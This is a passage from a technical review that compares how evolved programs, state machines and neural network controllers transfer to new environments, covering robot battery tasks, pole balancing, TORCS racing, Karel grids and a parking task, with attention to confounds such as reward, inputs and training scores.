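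In the first task, avoiding obstacles, the researchers made the networks almost equal in size, with 216 weights in the symbolic network and 221 in the classical one. The symbolic networks averaged a score of 1197 and the classical ones 1132. Size cannot explain this difference, but both scores come from the training arena.

The second task added a battery that lasted 285 time steps. The robot could recharge in an area marked by a light, where a full charge took 100 steps. It scored points for moving forward anywhere else. Godzik and colleagues compared the two direct networks with two supervisors. A supervisor is a network that selects one of four previously evolved behaviours at each step: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping or sweeping the area. One supervisor used classical behaviours and the other used symbolic ones. The researchers ran evolution ten times for each of the four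 designs.

The training arena had no obstacles. When the researchers added some, no controller reached the recharge area if an obstacle was in the way. Even the supervisors failed, although they had an obstacle-avoidance behaviour available. When the researchers evolved controllers with the obstacles present, all the designs did nearly as well as they had in the empty arena. The controllers therefore had enough capacity to handle obstacles but had not learned to in the original training.

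The other two tests gave different rankings. One used an arena three times larger, and the other made recharging take twice as long. In the table, the remaining score is the average training score minus the reported percentage loss.

| Design | Training score | Loss in larger arena | Remaining score | Slower recharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, classical | 6044 | a few percent | about 5,800 | all fail |
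| Direct, symbolic | 5902 | about 10% | about 5,300 | survives in half the trials |
| Supervisor, classical | 5845 | over 20% | below 4,700 | most never reach the recharge area |
| Supervisor, symbolic | 6442 | about 12.5% | about 5,600 | clearly the best |

The paper does not give sizes for these networks, but the stated designs imply roughly 130 weights for the direct classical network, 150 for the direct symbolic one and 140 for either supervisor. Each supervisor also runs networks for four behaviours, and the obstacle-avoidance network alone has more than 200 weights. In the larger arena, the two direct designs lost a smaller percentage than the much larger supervisors, as expected if smaller controllers cope better with new environments. With slower recharging, however, the smallest design failed completely and one of the largest did best.

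The strategies the robots learned explain both results, and counting weights would not have revealed them. Most of the direct networks stayed near the recharge area and entered it more or less at random, so a larger arena hardly affected them, but they never stopped to recharge fully. The supervisors explored, and in the larger arena they turned back too late. But the symbolic supervisor waited in the recharge area until its battery was full, however long that took.

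The percentage loss has the same weakness as the generalisation gap. The symbolic supervisor lost a larger percentage of its score than the direct symbolic network in the bigger arena, but it started from a higher score and still scored higher there.

Godzik and colleagues varied one kind of complexity, the number of behaviours that a supervisor could choose from. Adding four useless or harmful behaviours, such as driving into the nearest wall, slowed evolution at first but hardly changed the final scores. Adding 20 made the results only a little worse. The team did not test supervisors with the added behaviours in a new arena, so this shows only that supervisors can evolve to ignore many surplus behaviours.

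### Programs that adapt during an episode

The test environments described so far stay the same throughout each episode. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) studies changes that happen while the controller is running. Its method, AutoRobotics-Zero, evolves programs from basic mathematical operations. A program has memory that lasts from one step to the next and can include up to six extra functions that run only when one stored number is smaller than another.

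In the main task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk at 1 metre per second. At a random moment, all the motors in one leg failed, and no sensor reported the failure. The best evolved program had 608 adjustable numbers and fewer than 40 lines. The researchers compared it with a feedforward network that had at least 2,592 weights and an LSTM (a network with memory) that had at least 9,216.

Kelly and colleagues tested the best controller of each kind in 100 episodes for each failed leg. A mean reward below 400 meant that most episodes ended in a fall. The evolved program avoided falling whichever leg failed, although it had trouble moving forward without the front left one. The feedforward network could handle only the loss of the back right leg, and the LSTM could not handle losing any leg.

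The evolved program reduces its 37 sensor readings to one of four cases. At each step, it multiplies the readings by changing weights and adds the results. It then compares the sum with two numbers in its memory, which rise and fall in a steady rhythm. The sum can be below both numbers, above both, or between them, with either one the larger. The sensors influence the robot's actions only through these four cases, so the program uses at most two bits of sensor information per step.

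During normal walking, the four cases occur in a regular pattern. When a leg fails, the sensor number changes markedly but the two rhythms hardly change, which disrupts the pattern in a way that depends on which leg has failed. The robot's actions change almost immediately, and Kelly and colleagues conjecture that the new pattern triggers this.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, so it doesn't show that smaller controllers are more robust. Training included leg failures, so the held-out tests covered a familiar kind of change. The neural networks' best training reward after a million trials was 360, compared with 570 for the best evolved program. They had not learned the task well enough for the test to provide much evidence about transfer. Their training algorithm also optimised a single score, while the evolutionary search rewarded both walking and staying upright.

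Kelly and colleagues ran the evolutionary search 20 times with the optional extra functions and 20 times without them. Only runs with the functions produced a program that could survive the loss of any leg, which again suggests that structure matters.

The researchers also created a simpler task with real OOD tests. A cart must keep a pole upright while the track tilts, the motor's strength changes or friction in the joint varies. One evolved program has 11 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 1,000 weights in the feedforward network and more than 4,500 in the LSTM. It keeps three running quantities that combine past observations and actions. One of them adds each new reading to its previous value, so the controller can correct a persistent error, such as a pole that leans because the track has tilted. The integral term of a PID controller works on the same principle, adding up past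 errors.

Programs and LSTMs trained only on the unchanging task did not adapt to any of the changes. Both kinds adapted when training included the changes. The evolved programs did better when changes were sudden, scoring near the maximum of 1000. When changes were gradual, the best LSTM had the best overall results, despite having over 400 times as many weights.

In a further experiment, Kelly and colleagues kept the track, motor and joint unchanged during training, but added drifting noise to the controller's actions and hid the cart's position and the pole's angle. The evolved programs then scored at least 700 on average on every kind of gradual change, none of which had occurred in training. The LSTMs did not adapt to all of them. A score of about 800 means the pole stayed up until the last change was over, so 700 is respectable but short of full success.

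The study's most relevant results concern training conditions. Evolved programs failed to transfer after ordinary training but transferred fairly well after training with noise and missing sensors. The paper does not compare the sizes of the two sets of programs. The test changes may also have been more familiar than they seem, because a drifting offset in the motor command pushes the cart to one side, somewhat like a tilted track.

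Memory makes a controller more complex, but it can be essential when conditions vary. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas for control tasks, penalizing those with more nodes. Some controllers had only a formula for each action, while others also had formulas that updated a memory. When properties of the environment varied between episodes, only the controllers with memory performed well. However, Kelly and colleagues found programs without memory that could handle sudden changes in the cart task.

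### Balancing two poles from 625 starting states

A standard test from neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, allows a rough comparison across methods. Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996) introduced it in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*. A network must keep two poles of different lengths upright on a cart by pushing the cart. It receives the positions of the cart and poles but not their velocities, so it has to determine from successive readings which way the poles are moving.

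During evolution, every trial begins from the same state, with the long pole slightly tilted. The best network of each generation must then balance the poles for 100,000 steps, and afterwards for 1,000 steps from each of 625 other starting states. These states are every combination of five values each for the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the long pole's angle and its angular velocity. A network counts as a solution if it succeeds from at least 200 of them. The starting states are out of distribution, but the physics stays the same.

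In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) compared their own method, NEAT, with cellular encoding and ESP on this test. NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden neurons (those between the inputs and outputs) and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Cellular encoding evolves instructions for growing a network, and ESP evolves networks with a set number of hidden neurons. *Neuroevolution with Analog Genetic Encoding* (Dürr, Mattiussi and Floreano, 2006) added a fourth method, AGE, which encodes a network in a string of letters. All the figures are averages over 20 runs.

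| Method | Networks evaluated | Successful starts out of 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular encoding | 840,000 | 300 |
| ESP | 169,466 | 289 |
| NEAT | 33,184 | 286 |
| AGE | 25,065 | 317 |

The success rates of the first three methods did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Dürr and colleagues report no significance test for AGE's slightly higher score. Search effort differed by a factor of more than 30, with no sign that a longer search led to better or worse transfer.

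NEAT's solutions had between zero and two hidden neurons. Stanley and Miikkulainen do not report the number of hidden neurons for the other two methods on this task. They report that NEAT used at most four hidden neurons on an easier version, in which the network receives the velocities, while methods with fixed networks used ten. That version did not include the 625 starts, so those sizes cannot be paired with the scores in the table.

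Small networks achieved both excellent and mediocre results on this test. Dürr and colleagues show one very small network that succeeded from 525 of the 625 starts, and remark that simple structures can obtain high scores. But their method tends to produce small networks, and its average was only 317. NEAT's networks were also tiny, and they averaged 286.

Researchers tested successive champions until one reached the pass mark of 200, so the published averages exclude every network that scored lower. This makes any relation with size harder to detect, because if larger networks failed more often, the only sign would be a longer search. Dürr and colleagues also found that training fitness did not correlate well with performance on the long test and the 625 starts. Some populations with high fitness never produced a solution, while others with fairly low fitness produced good ones quickly.

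### Varied training with networks of the same size

In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2024) changed the training conditions while keeping the size of each network fixed. They evolved controllers for four simulated tasks, using 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies, and repeated each setting 30 times. In the cart-and-pole task, for example, the pole's length and mass varied, and in the walking tasks the dimensions of the legs did. The controllers received no information about which body they had.

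The clearest comparison comes from the cart-and-pole task, where a network with 121 weights handled 37% of a broad range of poles after training with one pole and 69% after training with 64. Network size could not have predicted this improvement because it was the same in both cases. Training with 64 poles took 68% more generations on average, so variety was not the only difference, but that increase was small compared with the 64-fold increase in poles.

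In the walking tasks, more varied training also helped on unfamiliar bodies but reduced performance on the standard one, so a comparison on the standard body alone would have favored the controllers that transferred worst. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the number of bodies the controllers handled well rose from 14 to 112, while the median return on the standard body fell from 1482 to 562. For Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the return on the standard body fell from 2420 to 843, and the number of bodies handled well stayed below 30.

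The amount of computation available to the controllers varied somewhat in these walking tasks. When one network could not handle all the training bodies, the algorithm set aside the difficult ones and evolved another network for them. With 64 bodies, it produced an average of 2.3 networks for Ant and 3.1 for Walker2D. The total number of weights therefore rose with the variety of training. Only the cart-and-pole task always used a single network.

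The order in which the bodies appeared also mattered. Triebold and Yaman compared four schedules in two of the tasks, using the same network design for every schedule. Gradual changes from one body to the next gave the best generalisation, and a schedule with larger random jumps gave the worst.

A controller's structure can also affect how well it handles changes to a robot's body. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that soft-robot controllers that represented the body's parts as a graph were more robust to such changes than ordinary feedforward networks with a fixed list of inputs. This comparison varied the controllers' structure and did not isolate the effect of their size.

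### Graphs of small programs

A tangled program graph is a controller made of small evolved programs that pass control to one another. At each decision point, several programs read the same sensors, and the program with the highest output determines where control goes next. The path ends at an action node, which sets the motor commands. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) compared these graphs with a simpler design with only one action node. The simulated two-legged runner, Half Cheetah, faced five obstacles: a wall, a low tunnel, a maze, a jump and a set of stairs.

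Controllers of the simpler design that trained on one obstacle almost always failed on the others. On a scale where controllers trained on an obstacle average 1, those trained on a different obstacle scored between 0 and 0.12, and those trained without obstacles scored between 0 and 0.06. But controllers of the same design, also trained without obstacles, kept enough of their performance on runners with altered body sizes that Vacher and colleagues rejected body size as a test of separate skills.

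When training included all five obstacles, the more elaborate graph controllers did better than the simpler design, but only with a selection method that preserved specialists in each obstacle. The advantage was large and statistically significant over ten runs per method. The test was held out, but it used the same five obstacles in random positions and order.

The best graph had two decision points and five action nodes. It scored 0.95 on the tunnel, 0.77 on the stairs and 0.74 on the wall, but only 0.32 on the maze and 0.16 on the jump. Its decision rules fit on a few lines. For example, one program outputs the tangent of −0.75 times the sum of a joint angle and the obstacle's identification number.

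Such a rule is easy to read, but there is little reason to expect it to work for a sixth obstacle. The identification numbers are arbitrary, and evolution fitted the formula to only five of them. A new number would still select some path in the graph, but nothing in the formula would make that path suitable. Vacher and colleagues acknowledge that their agents receive no description of an obstacle's structure.

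Other recent work combines varied training with readable programs for visual tasks. *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* introduced evolved graphs of simple image operations and limited their size. In the follow-up *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026) evolved such programs under several conditions, because earlier ones tended to get stuck on mediocre strategies and to fail when conditions changed. On average, the new programs outscored human players in the Atari games Pong (19.5 vs. 14.6) and Bowling (172 vs. 161), but not in Freeway (26.1 vs. 29.6). These scores show that readable programs can play well from images, but they don't separate the effect of varied training from that of program size.

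### Few runs, chosen tests and unequal training scores

Many of these comparisons rest on very few independent controllers. Kelly and colleagues tested one champion of each kind on the walking robot. A hundred episodes give a precise estimate of each champion's performance, but little evidence of whether another run of the same method would produce an equally robust one. The paper analyses a program from only one of the 20 evolutionary runs with the extra functions, and another winner might have had a different size and weakness.

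The researchers also chose the test settings, sometimes in ways that determined the result. Vacher and colleagues wanted obstacles that required separate skills, so the lack of transfer between obstacles was a design goal. Triebold and Yaman varied both legs of a robot equally, so they did not test the uneven damage that a real robot might suffer. Godzik and colleagues' symbolic supervisor would have looked rather fragile if they had tested only the larger arena, and like the most robust design if they had tested only slower recharging.

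Finally, none of the studies compared small and large controllers with equal training scores. The neural networks for the walking robot scored much lower than the evolved program before testing began. In the battery task, average training scores ranged from 5845 to 6442. Such differences confound any comparison by size.

Barate and Manzanera nearly had the data for a proper ranking study. They ran a final population of 400 programs for each structure in both the old room and the new one. If they had also recorded each program's size, they could have compared small and large programs with similar scores in the old room. But programs from one evolutionary run share much of their code through common ancestors, so 400 of them provide far less evidence than 400 independent programs. A reliable estimate would require many separate runs and a new room that nobody had used to choose the programs.

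## Comparisons of programmatic and neural policies

Several influential papers report that short programs in a domain-specific language keep working in new environments where neural policies fail. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) lists better generalisation to unseen environments among the advantages of short programmatic policies. Much of the evidence comes from out-of-distribution tests in car racing, the Karel grid world and a parking task.

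However, the programs and networks in these studies differed in more than size. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) repeated the comparisons with changes to the networks' rewards and inputs, and most of the programs' advantage disappeared. This conference paper revises the group's 2025 paper on programmatic benchmarks.

### Programs that drive a racing car

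In the car-racing simulator TORCS, a controller receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wrote controllers for TORCS in a small language with arithmetic, comparisons and two operations on a sensor's history. One returns a single earlier reading, and the other combines the last few readings, for example by adding them.

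A template restricts the search to PID controllers and if-then-else tests that switch between them. A PID controller pushes a sensor reading towards a target. Its output is a weighted sum of the current error, the total of recent errors and the error's rate of change.

The learning method, NDPS, has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to drive with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, and record its actions.
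2. Fit several programs to those actions, drive with each one, and keep the program with the highest reward.
3. Generate programs of similar structure, giving priority to shorter ones, and adjust their numbers to find the closest imitation of the network.
4. Drive with the new program, compute the network's action in each situation the program got into, and add these to the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

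One resulting program controls the accelerator:

`if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then PID(RPM, target 0.44) else PID(RPM, target 0.40)`

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the middle of the track, and RPM is the engine speed. Both PID controllers use the weights 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. The program reads only two of the 29 sensors.

Verma and colleagues trained on two tracks and tested each controller on two others.

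| Training track | New track | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | finishes | crashes after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | finishes | crashes after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | finishes | crashes after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | finishes | crashes after 3,232 m |

The program was also more robust to faulty sensors. When the TrackPos and RPM sensors each had a 50% chance of failing, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the network drove only 21 metres, even though its other 27 sensors still worked.

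But the program drove more slowly and steered more smoothly than the network. The network lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 54 seconds and Aalborg in 110, while the program took 62 and 159. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of steering was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. A controller that drives slowly and smoothly is less likely to leave the road at an unfamiliar bend, whether it is a program or a network.

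The study came close to testing complexity within one language. The researchers also searched for programs without if-then-else tests, and these were almost as fast as the full version, at 61.60 seconds against 61.56 on CG-Speedway-1 and 165 against 159 on Aalborg. However, they tested only the full version on the new tracks, so nobody knows whether the simpler programs would have transferred better or worse.

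### Faster programs and lost transfer

The 2019 paper introduced PROPEL, a successor to NDPS that starts with a program instead of a network. In the racing experiments, this program was a simple hand-written PID controller. PROPEL trains a network to add corrections to the program's actions, fits a new program to the combined behaviour, and repeats both steps with the new program. Its language and results are similar to those of NDPS. One PROPEL program for the accelerator has the same structure as the one above, with a position threshold of 0.011 and targets of 0.45 and 0.39.

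Verma and colleagues trained controllers on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, which gives 20 pairs of tracks. They ran each method 25 times and reported the median lap time, counting a crash as an infinitely long lap. The median run finished on 10 of the 20 pairs for the programs and on two for the DDPG networks.

On eight pairs of training and test tracks, only the programs finished. In five of those pairs, the networks had trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and 68% and 92% of them, respectively, crashed on those same tracks. Their crashes elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer, because most of them had never learned to drive. On the other three training tracks, which most networks learned, the programs finished on five of 12 pairs and the networks on two.

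The programs' own results suggest that speed matters. The table gives their average speed on the training track, calculated from track length and median lap time.

| Training track | Average speed | New tracks finished, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 34 m/s | 1 |
| E-Road | 27 m/s | 1 |
| Ruudskogen | 26 m/s | 2 |
| Aalborg | 18 m/s | 3 |
| Alpine-2 | 15 m/s | 3 |

Programs that drove more slowly in training finished more new tracks. Part of this pattern comes from the tests, because a program trained on an easy track was tested only on the other tracks, which were mostly harder.

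The hand-written starting controller averaged about 10 m/s and finished all five tracks without a crash. The programs PROPEL produced were 1.6 to 3.3 times as fast, but many crashed on tracks that the starting controller could finish. The starting controller and its successors were all programs built from PID controllers, so a switch to neural networks does not explain the loss of transfer.

PROPEL can also produce decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. The trees were faster than the PID programs on every training track. They transferred less well than the PID programs but better than the networks. Speed could again explain the difference between the trees and the PID programs, but the trees may also have been larger.

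### Networks with less reward for speed

Rajabpour and colleagues tested the speed explanation by halving the weight on speed in the networks' reward. The original reward rises with the car's speed along the track and falls when the car strays from the centre. With that reward, all three networks trained for each comparison crashed on the new tracks, while the NDPS programs finished in all three of their runs.

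In the 2025 version of the study, 13 of the 30 networks trained with the new reward learned to complete the easier training track. Of these 13, 76% also finished the first new track and 69% the second. Another 15 networks trained on the Aalborg track. Four learned to complete it, and all four also finished both of its test tracks.

The networks still received all 29 sensor readings, so transfer required neither a short program nor fewer inputs. The remaining difference from NDPS is too small to support a firm conclusion, because three controllers that each have a 69% chance of finishing a new track will all finish it about a third of the time.

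More than half of the networks never learned the easier training track, and 11 of 15 never learned Aalborg. This makes the method unreliable, but a user can spot the failed networks during training and discard them. The Aalborg result comes from only the four networks that learned the track, and four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs found by NDPS and PROPEL would stop transferring if they were better optimised for the training tracks. The crashes of PROPEL's faster programs give this some support. If the conjecture is right, part of the programs' original advantage came from a language too restrictive to express very fast driving, or from a search too weak to find it.

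Restricting the policy language can help when the reward encourages recklessness. A language that permits only PID controllers may prevent a risky strategy that a network would learn, much as a speed limiter would. But the protection depends on which behaviours the language excludes. A program that always accelerates is shorter than the PID program but would crash at the first corner.

### Programs for a larger grid

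In the Karel grid world, each task has its own goal, such as climbing a staircase or escaping a maze. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a system that writes Karel programs from rewards alone. The programs' only inputs are the results of yes-or-no tests of nearby cells.

LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs, with an average length of 18 tokens and a maximum of 44. It trains one network to turn each program into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into a program. Additional training objectives favor similar numbers for programs that behave alike.

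It then searches for a program for each task. It samples many lists of numbers, decodes them into programs, and runs the programs. It shifts its sampling towards the lists whose programs earned the most reward, and repeats the process until the search converges or reaches its limit.

For StairClimber, a suitable program can be very short:

`while not markersPresent: turnLeft, move, turnRight, move`

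If the agent starts facing the stairs, this loop climbs one step at a time until it reaches the goal marker. The program does not specify the number of steps, so it works on staircases of any length.

Trivedi and colleagues trained controllers on small grids and tested them on 100-by-100 grids. They compared LEAPS with a decision tree and two kinds of network. One network received the whole grid as input, while the other received the same inputs as the programs and had a recurrent memory (an LSTM).

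| Controller | StairClimber, 12×12 | StairClimber, 100×100 | Maze, 8×8 | Maze, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network with the programs' perceptions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Decision tree | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Network with the whole grid | 1.00 | 0.00 (retrained) | 1.00 | 0.00 (retrained) |

LEAPS transferred perfectly, but most of the other controllers' zeros are not failures of transfer. The network that sees the whole grid has an input whose size depends on the grid, so it could not be moved to a larger one. New networks trained from scratch on the larger grid failed to learn. The other network and the decision tree had barely learned StairClimber on the small grid, so they had almost nothing to transfer. A controller with a good training return did badly on the large grid only in Maze.

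The decision tree also complicates the contrast between programs and networks. It is itself a programmatic policy, and it transferred badly in Maze too.

### The same perceptions and one remembered action

The recurrent network's failure in Maze is harder to explain, since it had the same perceptions as the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that its memory was the cause. An agent needs some memory, because it can have the same view going up a staircase as going down. But instead of a recurrent memory, they gave a feedforward network with only 32 hidden units its own last action as an extra input.

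In the 2025 version, 30 such networks averaged 1.00 on 100-by-100 grids in StairClimber, Maze, TopOff (adding markers to marked cells) and FourCorner (collecting a marker from each corner). Even on small grids, LEAPS had averaged only 0.81 in TopOff and 0.45 in FourCorner. The exception for the networks was Harvester, where the agent must collect a marker from every cell. They scored 0.59 on small grids and 0.04 on large ones.

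These networks should transfer well to large grids because they can receive few distinct inputs. Four yes-or-no perceptions and five possible last actions give only 80 combinations once an episode is under way, however large the grid is. Training on a small grid with many starting positions can cover most of the combinations that matter, so a large grid presents the network with hardly any new inputs.

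Yang and colleagues' theorem about rules that ignore irrelevant inputs applies to wall-following in mazes, because that strategy depends only on the nearby walls and the last move, whatever the size of the maze. Harvester is different because, after harvesting a large area, the agent may have to find its way to markers it cannot perceive.

A recurrent network lacks this protection, even when it receives the same perceptions. Its memory stores continuous values, which may drift to values that never occurred in training, especially when test episodes are much longer than training episodes. In the re-analysis, Maze episodes could last up to 100 steps in training and up to 100,000 in testing.

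This is the best support for simplicity in the re-analysis, but the relevant measure is the information that reaches the controller, not its number of tokens or weights. Memory was also not the only difference, because Rajabpour and colleagues tuned the network's training settings and, where feasible, trained on every possible placement of the agent and goal. A recurrent network with the same tuning and training might have done better than the original one.

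### Getting out of a parking space

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (2020), Inala, Bastani and colleagues studied tasks that require repeating a behaviour more times than in training. In one task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. It can drive straight out of a wide space, but it has to move forwards and backwards several times to leave a narrow one.

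The controllers are state machines. Each mode has a simple rule for choosing the action, and conditions on the sensor readings determine when the controller switches modes. In the Parking example, each mode uses a constant speed and steering angle.

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Switch when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | the car in front is within 0.31 (go to mode 2), or the sideways position is at most −1.13 (go to mode 3) |
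| 2: backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | the car behind is within 0.33 (go to mode 1) |
| 3: forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | the car is parallel to the lane (stop) |

The controller alternates between the first two modes for as long as necessary. Nothing in it specifies how many times to do so.

To learn such a controller, the method first uses the car's equations of motion to compute a good sequence of actions from each of several starting positions. These sequences, the "teacher", have no loops. The method then fits a state machine, the "student", to all the sequences together. It alternates between recomputing the sequences, favouring ones that the state machine is likely to reproduce, and refitting the state machine. Inala and colleagues report that the resulting state machines, with at most four modes, succeeded beyond the training distribution, while standard deep-learning policies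 did well only on the original tasks.

Rajabpour and colleagues ran this method 30 times on Parking and trained 15 networks with DQN. The gap between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. They evaluated every controller from 100 starting states in each setting. Which method did better depended on the measure used.

| Measure, 2025 version | State machines | Networks |
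|---|---|---|
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |
| Fall in average success | 10 points | 68 points |
| Controllers that succeeded from all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks' average test success is two percentage points higher than the state machines', which is practically a tie. The state machines have a far smaller generalisation gap, but mainly because most of them did poorly in training. Only two controllers never failed in the test, and both were state machines. That is weak evidence by itself, since two runs picked at random from the 45 would both be state machines 44% of the time.

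A fairer comparison uses only controllers that succeeded from every training start. Both of the state machines that did so also succeeded from every test start, but none of the six networks did. If the type of controller made no difference, the two controllers that succeeded from every test start would both be state machines only one time in 28.

This comparison holds training return equal, as a ranking study would, and it favours programs, but it covers only eight controllers and was not planned in advance. The two methods also used different information about the task, because the state machines' teacher used the car's equations of motion while the networks learned by trial and error from a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had designed. Giving both types of controller the same teacher could isolate the effect of the state-machine form.

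### Two conditions for transfer

According to *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), a representation permits OOD generalisation if its policy space contains a policy that generalises (expressivity) and the search algorithm can find that policy (discoverability). The paper uses these two conditions in place of the contrast between programs and networks. On this account, both programs and networks could already express a good solution in the three benchmarks, and changing the reward or the inputs helped the networks find one.

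Inala and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. They called a class of policies realisable if it contains one that solves the problem in all environments, and identifiable if that policy can be learned from limited data. They argued that state machines have both properties in tasks with simple repetition.

There is good evidence that discoverability matters for programs too. When Verma and colleagues removed the PID template from NDPS, the language could express more programs, but in 12 hours the search found none that could complete a lap. PROPEL also depended on a good starting policy. When it began from a DDPG network instead of the hand-written controller, the resulting programs failed on several tracks.

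In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) compared LEAPS's search through lists of numbers with a direct search through programs. In a thesis based on the same work, Carvalho (2024) reports that simple hill climbing, which makes small changes to a program and keeps those that improve it, found much better policies than LEAPS. Both searches used the same language, so expressivity cannot explain the difference. The search through lists of numbers was more likely to stop at a program that was better than its neighbours but still poor.

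Other search methods turn the choice between program parts into continuous weights, which gradient descent can adjust. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, point out that performance often drops sharply when such a method converts the weights into an ordinary program, because the conversion can discard branches that training had optimised. Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, note that earlier programmatic methods struggled with long, repetitive tasks, even though loops are supposed to be a strength of programs.

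Program length can affect both conditions. A strict length limit may exclude every program that generalises, while a search that tries short programs first, as NDPS roughly does, will find a good program sooner if it is short. Whether this helps depends on the language, as the corridor example showed.

The two conditions help diagnose a failure but do not predict one. A search that can find a policy that generalises may still select another with the same training return. In the corridor, a search that tries programs in order of length will stop at `move right` before it reaches `move direction goal`. The training setup has to make the search prefer the better policy, for example through more varied levels, a restriction on the inputs or a different reward. The conditions do not show which of these will work for a given task.

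### A maze with wide corridors

Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task on which they expect programs to have a real advantage. In an ordinary Karel maze, the agent can follow the wall on its right, which requires almost no memory. Their Sparse Maze has corridors two cells wide and fewer walls to guide the agent. Finding a shortest path requires a record of the places already explored, which a program can keep in a stack or queue. Neural networks often have trouble learning such data structures.

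FunSearch is a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves a program. Using the model Qwen 2.5-Coder, it produced breadth-first search after 21 rounds on mazes of 20 by 20 cells. This algorithm explores all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on, keeping the unexplored ones in a queue. The program scored 1.00 on both the original mazes and mazes of 100 by 100 cells. Thirty recurrent networks averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

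The result comes from a single run of FunSearch. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that was very probably in the language model's training data. The experiment therefore shows that the system can retrieve a suitable algorithm, but not that a program search would discover one from maze rewards alone.

Another weakness is that breadth-first search often moves from one unexplored cell to another far away. A real agent would have to walk there, and Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes an agent that can jump between cells. The code in the 2025 version avoids the walking by reading the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator and planning a complete route before the agent moves. The program therefore had information that the agent described in the paper, which senses only the cells around it, would lack. The re-analysis criticises the same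 kind of mismatch in earlier work.

The networks' low scores on the small mazes also mean they had no successful strategy to transfer. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the scores do not show whether a controller found a shortest path.

Even so, the example illustrates that shorter programs do not always transfer better. If a task requires the agent to remember where it has been, breadth-first search will transfer, even though it takes dozens of lines, while the one-line rule "follow the right wall" will not.

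### What programs can do that networks find hard

Programs still have several advantages after the re-analysis. For example, a loop or a counter can express "repeat until done" exactly, for any number of repetitions. A network can approximate the same behaviour over the lengths it was trained on, but small errors may add up over longer ones. Of the three original benchmarks, this seems to have mattered only in parking, and even there the repetition does not strictly require a loop. A controller runs once per time step, so a decision tree that receives the last action as input could also keep reversing until the car behind is close.

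Programmatic policies have a clearer advantage in verification. For the NDPS accelerator program, Verma and colleagues proved that if the changes across the latest RPM readings total less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between steps. A similar proof for a PROPEL program took 0.49 seconds. With the tools available in 2018, Verma and colleagues could not verify their DDPG network, which had three layers of 600 units.

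Unlike ordinary tests, these proofs cover every possible sequence of readings, including those on tracks that nobody has built. The programs' small size makes the proofs feasible. But the proofs are only about the programs' commands. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on the shape of the track and the grip of the tyres, so a proof of safe driving would need a model of both.

People can also repair a short program after it fails. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to edit LEAPS programs for three tasks where the system had done poorly. Three edits raised the average reward by 97%, and five raised it by 125%. Ease of repair is a practical reason to prefer readable controllers, although it does not help a user predict which ones will need repair.

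### How much of the gap could be due to complexity

In car racing, the reward explains most of the original gap in transfer between programs and networks. Networks that read all 29 sensors transferred once they had less incentive to drive fast, and programs transferred less well when PROPEL made them faster. However, nobody has compared programs and networks that drive at the same speed, so complexity could still have a small effect.

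In Karel, the original gap between programmatic and neural policies disappears in four of five tasks when a small network receives the same perceptions as the programs, along with its own last action. Complexity may have contributed to that gap in that the earlier networks had more information or memory than they needed. In these four tasks, no difference remains that the length of the programs could explain.

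Parking is the only benchmark where programmatic and neural controllers with equal training returns still perform differently in new environments. The state machines have few modes and constant actions, which may have made a strategy of repeated manoeuvres easier to find than one fitted to particular gap widths. Their teacher's access to the equations of motion is an equally plausible cause of the difference. Comparing state machines with two, four and eight modes, all trained the same way and perfect on the training gaps, would show whether fewer modes help.

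## Neural policies: network size, compressed behaviour and ignored information

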